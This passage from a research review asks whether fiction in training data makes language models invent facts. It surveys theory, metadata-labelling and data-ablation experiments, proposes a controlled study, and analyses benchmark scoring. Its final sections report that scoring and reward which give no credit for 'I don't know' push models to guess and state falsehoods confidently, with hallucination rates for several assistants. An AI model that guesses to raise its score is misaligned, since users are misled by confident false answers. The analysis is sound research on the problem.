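None of these experiments used novels, which differ from random biographies in important ways. Much of what a model learns from a novel, such as grammar, the meanings of words and how people behave in a quarrel, also helps it predict a newspaper, so the same memory serves both kinds of text. Gu and colleagues' theory doesn't account for this overlap because it assumes that the facts and the other text share no information.

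Other parts of a novel are more like the useless biographies. A minor character's home town, for example, appears once and doesn't help the model predict any other text. The details of a famous series appear often, but there are far fewer of them, so they resemble the biographies of the 1,000 people, which did no harm.

Shared patterns don't remove the competition entirely. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on symbolic facts and on conclusions that followed from them by rules. In everyday terms, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the numbers of training facts and conclusions fixed. They then set each model's confidence cutoff just low enough to accept every true statement and counted how many false ones also passed.

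Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false statements than models of the same size that had to learn fewer. The effect was smaller in larger models. Learning the conventions of fiction could also make a model accept more false statements, but so could learning a programming language, which few people blame for hallucination.

Fiction is also a small share of a modern corpus, which limits how many facts it can crowd out. Wettig and colleagues put creative writing at 1.9% of cleaned web text and 5.4% of what remains after the DCLM filter. If a developer replaced all of it with more of everything else, each remaining fact would appear about 2% to 6% more often. By the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured, that would help a model learn rare facts about as much as adding 2% to 5% more parameters. Replacing personal blogs, which make up 22.9% of cleaned web text,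 would help about as much as adding 25% more parameters.

This rough estimate covers only how often facts appear. It omits any memory the model had been using for patterns found only in novels, and it assumes that blogs contain none of the facts in question. Still, if crowding were a major cause of hallucination, it would be odd to focus on novels first.

### Missing facts and invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much their models knew, not how often they made things up. Gu and colleagues gave their models openings such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and checked whether the next words were right. A low score on this test shows that the model lacked the fact, but it doesn't show that the model would invent one, because the test gave it no real chance to say it didn't know.

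Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, theoretically link lack of memory to false claims. They consider a long list of random true statements hidden among a far larger number of plausible false ones. A model sees every true statement in training but can store only a limited number of bits about each. It must then give any statement a confidence between 0 and 1, with a logarithmic penalty for errors.

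One might expect such a model to forget some facts, or to become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory is different. The model gives every true statement the same high confidence, and also gives that confidence to a share q of the false ones. If the model stores b bits per fact,

q = 2⁻ᵇ

The model's memory works like a guest list that records only a short code for each name. Every guest gets in, but so does any stranger whose code matches. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts about 1 in 1,000 false statements. If other text took up enough memory to leave only 5 bits per fact, it would accept 1 in 32. A stricter confidence cutoff wouldn't help, because the accepted falsehoods have the same score as the facts.

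In this setting, the model makes errors even though it has seen every true fact, whereas Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns facts missing from the sample. Real citations usually appear in many places, and Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent citations because their capacity is limited. The errors in this setting give some support to that suspicion.

A system that is willing to reject some true statements can do much better. If it rejects a share m of the facts, Guo and Li's result for yes-or-no decisions becomes

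b ≥ (1 − m) log₂((1 − m) ÷ q) + m log₂(m ÷ (1 − q))

With 5 bits per fact and m = 0, this gives the same 1 in 32. With m = ½, q can fall to about 1 in 4,000, so the system would almost never accept a falsehood, but it would answer only half of the questions it might have answered. Losing memory therefore leads to more fabrication if the model keeps answering as many questions as before, but it doesn't have to if the model answers fewer.

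Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small models that learned 15,145 random strings of letters, and on Qwen3.5-2B, which they fine-tuned on real and random book numbers. The small models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. Both sets of models used between 12% and 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. But the researchers trained all of them to separate true strings from false ones. Pretraining doesn't label text as true or false, and most facts are less random than a book number, so the formula can't predict a chatbot's error rate.

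### Labelling the source

If useless text mainly slows learning, a developer might be able to reduce the harm without deleting any of it. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before every useful biography and left the useless ones unmarked. At 100 appearances per fact, this reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 appearances, the models stored as much as models trained on each fact 100 times with no useless text. As with Krasheninnikov's tags, the models could learn the token's value only from the training data.

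Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that web addresses could serve the same purpose in real corpora. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document but did not train the model to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the domain names out so that the model would also work without them.

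A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten multiple-choice tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels cut the data needed by a third.

This doesn't show that the labels made room for more facts. Scores rose by only 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They rose by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, but that test measures whether a model repeats falsehoods more than whether it invents them, and ordinary training on 240 billion tokens produced most of that gain. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They got the same average score when they replaced each domain name with a random string, which suggests that the labels help by showing which documents belong together.

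The choice of web address given with a question had a larger effect on some tests. Gao and colleagues compared the address of a trivia site with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The figures are percentages of correct answers on tests of school science and common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
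|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model's parameters were the same in every row, so the address changed how the model used its knowledge, not how much it had. This looks like genre inference, with the address as an unusually clear clue. Every question came with a list of answers, so the test can't show whether a trustworthy address makes a model invent fewer birthplaces.

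Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to repeat the main result using the same two-stage method with a different corpus and different tests, and found no improvement over ordinary training. They did find a benefit when they put full web addresses before 90% of the text throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, that model matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, its average score was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training.

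In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) averaged the successful methods over three runs and again found a gain of about one percentage point from web addresses. Detailed quality scores and detailed descriptions of topic and format also helped, but broad categories did not. These categories came from Wettig and colleagues' classifiers, which include "Creative Writing" as a format. However, the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter leaves only about 1.3% creative writing. The labels therefore had little fiction to separate from other text, so the result doesn't rule out labelling fiction as a remedy.

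Labels may even make a model worse at recognising the genre of unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sentences from artificial grammars, labelled half of the sentences with the rules that produced them, and then gave the models unlabelled openings to complete. With openings of five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two models did about equally well.

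The labelled model had apparently relied on the labels instead of learning to identify the grammar from a few symbols. This fits the finding that web addresses helped only with longer prompts. Labelling fiction could cause the same problem, because users often ask short questions and rarely put a web address in front of them.

Developers still use source labels in 2026. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models trained on news from different places, reports a "modest but consistent benefit" from keeping source information during pretraining. In the training data for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a released language model, each document is preceded by its content type, language, domain and source. The content types include code, book, paper and web. "Book" covers both novels and textbooks, so a model would need the domain or source label, or the text itself, to tell them apart.

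## Experiments that remove fiction or select factual sources

Roland and So came closest to an ablation of fiction with two versions of BERT, the model that fills in hidden words.

### BERT with and without novels

Both versions were trained on 2 billion words of English with the same settings. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from the website Smashwords, roughly the proportions used for the original BERT. Roland and So tested both models on passages from articles and novels they had kept out of training. They hid one word at a time and counted how often each model predicted it correctly.

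| Training text | Correct on Wikipedia | Correct on novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Three-quarters Wikipedia, one-quarter novels | 63% | 66% |

In terms of the training penalty, adding novels saved about 1.03 bits per hidden word on fiction and cost about 0.23 bits on Wikipedia.

That small difference may be due to the missing Wikipedia articles rather than to fiction. The second model saw a quarter less of Wikipedia, and replacing those articles with any other text might have had the same effect. Roland and So did not report results for a third model trained only on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. If that model had also scored 63%, the likely cause would be the missing articles and not the novels.

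Even on Wikipedia, the model trained with novels was consistently better at filling in a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you" and "she", verbs such as "know" and "want", and "could" and "would". It was worse at names. "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind the other model. The result for names bears most on facts, because filling in a name often takes knowledge of a particular person. One would expect a model that had seen fewer articles about people to do worse at this.

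In Roland and So's experiment, the novels improved pronouns and dialogue, while the model without novels filled its sentences with official-sounding names, places and dates. Those names are also evidence against their view that the main thing models gain from fiction is the ability to make up plausible people.

Roland and So generated those sentences by hiding a random word and replacing it with the model's guess, hundreds of times. One sentence from the Wikipedia-only model described parliamentary elections in British India, with "lok sabha" in brackets, on 17 October and 4 November 1902. British India had no elected parliament in 1902. The Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, did not exist until after independence, and its first elections ran from October 1951 to February 1952.

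Many Wikipedia articles open by saying that a country held parliamentary elections on a certain date. The model reproduced that formula with a country, an institution and a date that don't belong together. The corpus contained no novels, but it did include invented events, because Wikipedia has plot summaries. The sentence is only an illustration, because Roland and So did not count either model's false sentences. BERT was also not answering a question, and their procedure doesn't resemble the way a chatbot writes.

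The sentences from the other model were mostly fiction. About half contained dialogue and another quarter described what characters did or thought, even though novels made up only a quarter of the training words. Part of the reason may be that novels have shorter sentences, so they supplied more than a quarter of the training sentences. The procedure also favours common words. Still, the result suggests that a model with no clue to the genre may well write a story.

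### Adding novels to a generative model

BERT is a poor stand-in for the models people now use, which write text from left to right. The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes a test on such models. The Norwegian government wanted to know how much copyrighted books and newspapers contribute to language models so it could decide how to pay the writers. The library and two universities trained models with 7 billion parameters and tested fiction separately from other books.

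The researchers started with a model trained on 40 billion words that Norwegian copyright did not restrict. They then trained it for another 10,000 steps on one collection of texts at a time, and compared each resulting model with the original on 28 tasks.

| Text added in further training | Size of collection (billion words) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
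| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Fiction was the only collection tested that lowered the average. However, the tasks include translation, summarising and judging whether a review is positive, so a lower average doesn't mean that the model lost facts or invented more of them. The library highlights that the model with fiction in its training data wrote more varied text than any other model and was the worst at grammar and punctuation. The tests closest to measuring hallucination are in a group called "Fairness & Truthfulness", which combines factual reliability with social bias.

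The design also exaggerates what fiction would do in an ordinary corpus. The model finished its training on about 25 billion words consisting only of novels, and because the collection was small, it went through the same books about five times. It went through the newspapers only two or three times. In pretraining, novels would be a small share of the text throughout. The library trained another model from scratch on everything, including all the fiction, which came to about 6% of the words. That model ranked above the one without copyrighted text on truthfulness and world knowledge. The newspapers and non-fiction probably account for most of that advantage, but the fiction evidently did not cancel it.

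*FictionalQA* provides a little evidence about how invented text affects factual knowledge. After training on a mixture with 5% invented documents, models were no better at predicting the right answers to real trivia questions, and some of the stronger ones became slightly worse. The experiment didn't vary the share of invented text, so it can't show whether a larger share would have done more harm.

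### Removing one source at a time

The Norwegian experiment added text to a trained model, whereas an older experiment removed sources and trained models from scratch. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided The Pile into nine kinds of source and trained nine 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving a different kind out of each. They fine-tuned every model to answer questions, then tested it on 27 sets of questions. The figures are relative to a model trained on all of The Pile.

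| Source removed | Share of The Pile | Average change | Questions based on Wikipedia | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −3.2 | −8.0 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −2.0 | −5.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 | −4.4 |
| Academic writing | 13% | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 | −0.8 | −3.5 |

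Removing books hurt performance more than removing any other source except Common Crawl. If books mainly taught models to make things up, removing them should have helped or done little harm. Removing books also lowered scores on questions based on Wikipedia by more than removing Wikipedia did. This is partly because The Pile contained over three times as much text from books as from Wikipedia, and because other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia says.

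But "books" here includes both novels and non-fiction. Most were probably non-fiction, judging by Reisner's count of the books used for LLaMA, so the loss may have come from removing histories and biographies. The Norwegian results are consistent with this, since non-fiction books helped and fiction did not. Each figure also comes from a single model, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Longpre and colleagues measured how well models answer questions, not how often they invent an answer or decline to give one. Many of their tests also supply a passage that contains the answer, so a model can do badly because it reads poorly, even if it has lost no facts. The large drop on common-sense questions suggests that books, including novels, teach a model something about ordinary life that is hard to learn from reference works.

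They also tested a filter that removes "low-quality" pages from web text, meaning pages unlike Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the worst 9% raised the average score by 2.5, even though the model then had less text to learn from. Removing the best 27% lowered it by 3.1. But this filter counts a well-edited novel as good text, so these results don't show what happens when developers select for accuracy.

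Retraining a model for every source takes a lot of computation, so later researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) uses machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular text, to see which scores fall. Its benchmarks include common-sense questions, arithmetic and programming. Unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, but it shows less reliably how the model would have behaved if it had never seen the text.

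### More Wikipedia for a trained model

If mixed sources are the problem, further training on a reliable source might fix an existing model. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They suggested that false and fictional text in the corpus might contribute to fabricated facts, such as their model's claim that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. They then continued training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone.

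This experiment did measure something close to fabrication. The model continued thousands of short prompts, and a program picked out the names of people, places and other things in its text. The error rate is the percentage of those names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Training | Error rate, ordinary sampling | Error rate, cautious sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.4% | 42.1% |
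| Further training on Wikipedia | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| The same, with the article's title before each sentence | 34.4% | 27.6% |
| The same, learning only from the second half of each sentence | 31.6% | 23.6% |

Training on more Wikipedia text did not change the error rate. Keeping the same articles but putting the article's title in front of every sentence reduced the error rate by about a third.

The titles probably helped because developers cut long documents into pieces for training. A piece of Barack Obama's article might describe "he" as a former senator from Illinois without naming him. The model then learns that senators come from Illinois, but not that this one was Obama, and it may attach the detail to somebody else. A title at the start of each piece identifies the person it is about.

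The last row of the table follows from a similar idea. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false because they don't claim anything yet, so the error comes later in the sentence. Lee and colleagues therefore ignored the training penalty on the first half of each sentence, so that the model learned only from the second half, where the facts usually are.

They used the same reasoning for the cautious sampling in the right-hand column. With ordinary sampling, a model picks each token at random from the most likely ones, taking just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability. Lee and colleagues narrowed this choice as the sentence went on. For the token in position t, the share of probability is

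pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

In the table, p and λ are both 0.9 and ω is 0.3. The first token comes from the top 90%, the second from the top 81%, and every token from the twelfth onwards from the top 30%. The next sentence starts again at 90%. This sampling method lowered the original model's error rate by 10 percentage points without further training. Much of what looked like bad knowledge therefore came from randomly choosing less likely words.

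However, about 14% of the output from the best version, with cautious sampling, ended in repetition, compared with 0.2% for the original model with ordinary sampling. It also used fewer different phrases, and text that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. The error measure is also imperfect. It counts a true name as an error if the article doesn't mention it, and it misses a false statement if all the names in it appear in the article. On 200 examples, the error rate agreed well with an expert's judgement (a correlation of −0.77, where −1 would be perfect), but less well with a majority vote that included two paid annotators (−0.46).

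The model had already learned from fiction and rumour, and further training on Wikipedia doesn't remove that, so the failure of plain Wikipedia training also doesn't show that a clean corpus would fail. The experiment does show that the form of factual text can matter more than the amount. Gao and colleagues later used a method similar to the title method, but with domain names, which identify a document's source rather than its subject. Other researchers have turned to fine-tuning on factual answers during post-training.

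### A model trained on science

Galactica, which Meta trained in 2022 mainly on scientific text, was the best-known attempt to build a model on reliable sources from the start. According to Longpre and colleagues, its corpus was 84% academic writing, such as papers and textbooks, 7% computer code, 7% web pages, and about 1% each books and Wikipedia. Even if all the books were novels, the corpus contained about as little fiction as that of any large model of the time.

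In November 2022 Meta released a public online demonstration that wrote summaries of a field or encyclopedia articles on request. Users soon posted examples of its output, including fluent articles on things that had never happened and references to papers that did not exist. Meta took the demonstration down after about three days.

Galactica shows that a model trained on a serious corpus can still fabricate, but not whether that corpus made fabrication more or less common. People were deliberately looking for absurd output and shared the worst of it, and nobody compared Galactica with an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web text. The scientific style may even have increased fabrication, since a request for an article on an imaginary subject calls for the confident tone of an encyclopedia.

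*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) later measured hallucination directly in Galactica and two models trained on more general text, Falcon and GPT-NeoX. It concludes that general web pages help reduce hallucination in finance, education and even science, where one would expect Galactica's corpus to be an advantage. However, the models also ranged in size from 20 to 40 billion parameters, and their developers cleaned the data differently, which the study names as a possible influence on its results.

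The same study found that models hallucinated more about people and things that rarely appear in training text. If rarity is the main problem, a narrow corpus can make hallucination worse by leaving information out. A corpus of scientific papers may include a dozen articles with a chemist's name on them but not the obituary that gives the chemist's birthplace.

### Textbooks written by language models

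Galactica's developers collected serious text that people had written. Microsoft's phi models rely instead on text that other language models write for the purpose. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, which trained on about 27 billion tokens. Roughly 20 billion of these were new "textbook-like" text, which its developers generated from 20,000 chosen topics. Only 6 billion tokens, all computer code, did not come from a language model. The corpus therefore contained no forum gossip, news or novels by human authors.

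Phi-1.5's training text still isn't entirely free of fiction. A textbook exercise about a shopkeeper with twelve apples is made up, and nobody asserts it as true. The text was meant to cover daily life and what people think and feel, which is hard to teach without made-up people. A language model can also introduce errors when it writes a textbook. But in tone and purpose, the corpus is as far from a collection of romance novels as a general model's training data is likely to get.

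Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a much larger successor in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, with 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Most of the training text was synthetic, but they also added carefully filtered web pages, papers and licensed books. They scored passages for factual content and reasoning before using them as source material. When a collected question lacked a reliable answer, they had a model answer it several times and kept the most common answer. They took these steps because they had found that small errors in the source material could seriously damage the synthetic text made from it.

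The results show that such a corpus affects reasoning and knowledge differently. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MATH contains competition math problems, and SimpleQA contains short questions, mostly about obscure facts. Higher scores are better.

| Model | GPQA | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 56.1 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| phi-3 (14 billion) | 31.2 | 44.6 | 7.6 |
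| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 42.9 | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 74.6 | 39.4 |

In December 2024, phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on science and mathematics problems but very badly on questions about obscure facts. It also did worse on those questions than its predecessor phi-3, which is the same size and was trained on a smaller proportion of synthetic text. Size explains much of the gap with GPT-4o, because a small model can store fewer rare facts, but it doesn't explain the gap with phi-3.

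The SimpleQA score measures knowledge, not fabrication. A model scores low whether it answers wrongly or says it doesn't know, so phi-4's score of 3.0 could reflect a lot of invention or very little. More directly, Abdin and colleagues report that models they trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests that depend on knowledge and hallucinated more.

This result is the opposite of what the common explanation predicts, since a corpus of clear, carefully checked lessons should lead to less invention than one that includes web pages. It makes more sense if models invent things because they lack facts. A synthetic textbook explains photosynthesis many times but doesn't give the birthplace of a minor botanist, which web pages sometimes do. A model trained only on the textbooks still learns to answer in a knowledgeable tone.

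Abdin and colleagues also argue that if a fact appears only on forums, a model will treat it as something people say on forums, and unlikely to come up in its conversations with users. The ability to distinguish genres, which should keep fiction in novels out of a model's answers, might therefore also keep out some true facts. This is their reason for rewriting web text in the style of a chatbot's answers, which makes the facts in it easier for the model to use. Rewriting would presumably make false claims easier to use too, which is a reason to check a forum post before rewriting it.

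### Choosing web pages by topic and format

Most developers still train largely on web pages and have to choose how much of each kind to include. Wettig and colleagues looked for a better mixture of their 24 topics and 24 formats. They trained 512 very small models on random mixtures, then fitted a statistical model that predicts test scores from the proportions of each category. They used it to search for the mixture predicted to score best on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and tested them on nine benchmarks.

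The new mixture raised the average score from 51.6% to 54.6%. Academic writing made up 16.9% of it, compared with 2.7% of the web, and tutorials made up 20.3%, compared with 3.6%. The share of news articles fell from 9.0% to 3.1%, even though journalists check their facts more carefully than most people who write tutorials. A mixture can therefore raise test scores without being made up of the most accurate sources.

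The share of pages about literature also fell, from 4.9% to 1.3%. The labels record topic rather than genre, so this drop doesn't measure how the share of novels changed. Under the labelling guidelines, an excerpt from a book about a first date belongs to "Social Life", not "Literature".

The two quality filters provide a better comparison. DCLM-fasttext keeps far more creative writing than FineWeb-Edu, so models trained on its selection should do clearly worse if stories did much harm. They scored slightly higher on average, 55.1% against 54.2%, and slightly lower on MMLU, 33.4% against 34.3%. When Wettig and colleagues applied their preferred mixture to both, the averages were almost identical, at 56.1% and 56.2%. The filters differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of stories, but changing their share by a few percentage points can't be decisive for these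 tests.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from the kinds of pages it favours. They copied the filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked the pages within each category at random. This kept 84% of the gain from FineWeb-Edu but only 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext. For DCLM-fasttext, the choice of pages within each category seems to matter more than the mix of topics and formats. Something similar may be true of accuracy, since a category such as "Knowledge Article" can include both careful and careless entries.

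The three-point gain is good evidence that choosing sources improves what a model can do. But all nine benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so the experiment did not measure whether the model invents facts or declines to answer.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the share of fiction in a modern generative model's training data and counted how often the model invented facts. Roland and So varied the fiction, but they used BERT and counted guessed words rather than invented facts. Lee and colleagues used a measure closer to a count of invented facts, but they did not vary the fiction.

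The main difficulty in designing such an experiment is deciding what should replace the novels. If more encyclopedia articles replace them, any improvement could come from the extra facts, and if nothing replaces them, the second model trains on less text. Every corpus should therefore contain the same factual documents, each repeated the same number of times, and differ only in the remaining text. If that remaining text made up 10% of each corpus, four corpora would cover the main possibilities.

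| Corpus | Factual text (90%) | Remainder (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Novels and short stories |
| 2 | Identical | The same stories, each with a label that says it is fiction |
| 3 | Identical | Computer code |
| 4 | Identical | Additional factual text |

The comparison between the first and third corpora matters most. If models trained on the two fabricate equally often, stories do no more harm than another kind of text that states few facts about the world. If only the model trained on the fourth corpus fabricates less, the benefit comes from adding facts rather than removing fiction. The second corpus tests a remedy that would let developers keep the stories. The "factual" part must be free of fan wikis and plot summaries.

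To count fabrications reliably, researchers need to know exactly what each model could have learned. They could write short encyclopedia entries about several thousand imaginary people and add them to the factual text, with some people appearing once, some ten times and some a hundred times. Another group would not appear in any of the training text. If a model gives a birthplace for someone in that group, it can't have learned it from the training text. If it gives the wrong birthplace for someone in the other groups, the researchers can check whether that answer occurs in the fictional stories.

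To test whether any extra errors come from mistaking the genre, researchers should ask each question in several forms, for example after an encyclopedia heading, after a line that could open a novel, and as a plain question. They should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Base models rarely abstain, so researchers should also give every model the same brief post-training, which makes "I don't know" a possible answer, and test each model before and after.

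The number of questions has to be large enough to detect a small effect. Suppose one model fabricates 40% of its answers and another 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each model would need about

n = 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,500

questions, or fewer if the analysis takes into account that both models answered the same ones. Chance differences between training runs matter as well, so each corpus needs at least three models. It would also be worth repeating the test with 2% fiction, close to its share of the web, and with 25%, as in Roland and So's experiment.

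A university could afford this experiment. The National Library of Norway suggested a similar design as an improvement on its own study: removing one collection at a time from the full corpus and training from scratch. It estimated that comparing the two approaches would take about five times the computing power of the original project, which had used 270,000 GPU-hours on models with 7 billion parameters. But the computation for a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model of the size that Wettig and colleagues used, trained on the same 29 billion tokens, needs less than a thirtieth of the computation of one of the main Norwegian models, so twelve such models would together need less than a single Norwegian one. Models this small might not learn many facts that appear only a few times, and researchers would need to check any difference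 they found in larger models.

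## How training goals and later fine-tuning change the rate of invention

Post-training can change how often a model invents facts even when the corpus stays the same. Suppose a base model assigns at most 8% probability to any one birthplace for Ellen Marsh. An assistant built from that model can name the most likely place, which will usually be wrong, or say it doesn't know. Neither reply requires more knowledge about Marsh, and which one the assistant gives depends largely on what its developers rewarded.

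### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that ties fabrication to one-off facts, and they also explain why fabrication survives post-training. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so abstaining never gives the highest expected score. A guess at Marsh's birthplace earns an average of 0.08 points, and even a random date for a stranger's birthday earns 1/365.

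Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If only correct answers earn points, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, although the second has also made 36 false statements. A developer who releases the higher-scoring model will release the one that guesses. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring would also push a model toward guessing.

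Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that some school examinations have used, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Abstaining always scores 0, and the expected score for answering is above 0 only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t, so the model should answer only in that case. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% gives 9. The table shows the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

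| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.08 | −0.84 | −2.68 | −8.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the model that abstained on 40 questions still scores 60, and the one that guessed drops to 28.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but its grading guidelines suggest that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the best-known tests reward guessing, and would rather change how existing benchmarks are scored.

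They also want the question to state the threshold. Without it, a heavy penalty favors cautious models over bold ones and a light penalty does the reverse, so the ranking depends on a choice not specified in the question. With it, a single model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

This argument is about incentives, which a developer can resist by rewarding abstention in its own training, however public leaderboards score it. Guessing is also sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that in programming, an attempt that might fail can still be worthwhile, whereas nobody benefits from a made-up fact.

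### How often current assistants guess

Artificial Analysis made that point when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The overall score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which matches a confidence threshold of 50%. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero.

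Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

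A rate of 50% means that a model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false. For three of these models, the published scores can be used to estimate the results per 100 questions. Opus 5.5, for example, had an overall score of 48. If half of its misses were wrong answers, it must have answered about 65 questions correctly and 17 wrongly. The last column shows what each model would have scored with a penalty of 3 points.

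| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Opus 5.5 knows the most and would win if wrong answers cost nothing. With a penalty of 1, Carbon wins and Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Argon. With a penalty of 3, both Gemini models are far ahead. (Opus 5.5 might have declined more questions if someone had told it about the heavier penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated.)

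These differences can't be attributed to the training data, because the companies don't publish their corpora. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sums up what Google's documentation discloses about Argon's training data as "the usual variety of data sources". The models also differ in size and post-training. The gap between 4% and 59% is therefore not evidence that Google used more or fewer novels than OpenAI.

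Comparing successive models from one company is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the original questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but it answered only about 55% correctly, judging by Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy.

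The newer Gemini model differed from the older one mostly in how it handled questions it couldn't answer, and its share of right answers rose by only two points. We would expect this if the developers had trained it to abstain. A better corpus may have contributed, but if that had been the main cause, the share of right answers should have risen more. Greater knowledge also doesn't guarantee fewer guesses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test and a hallucination rate of 86%.

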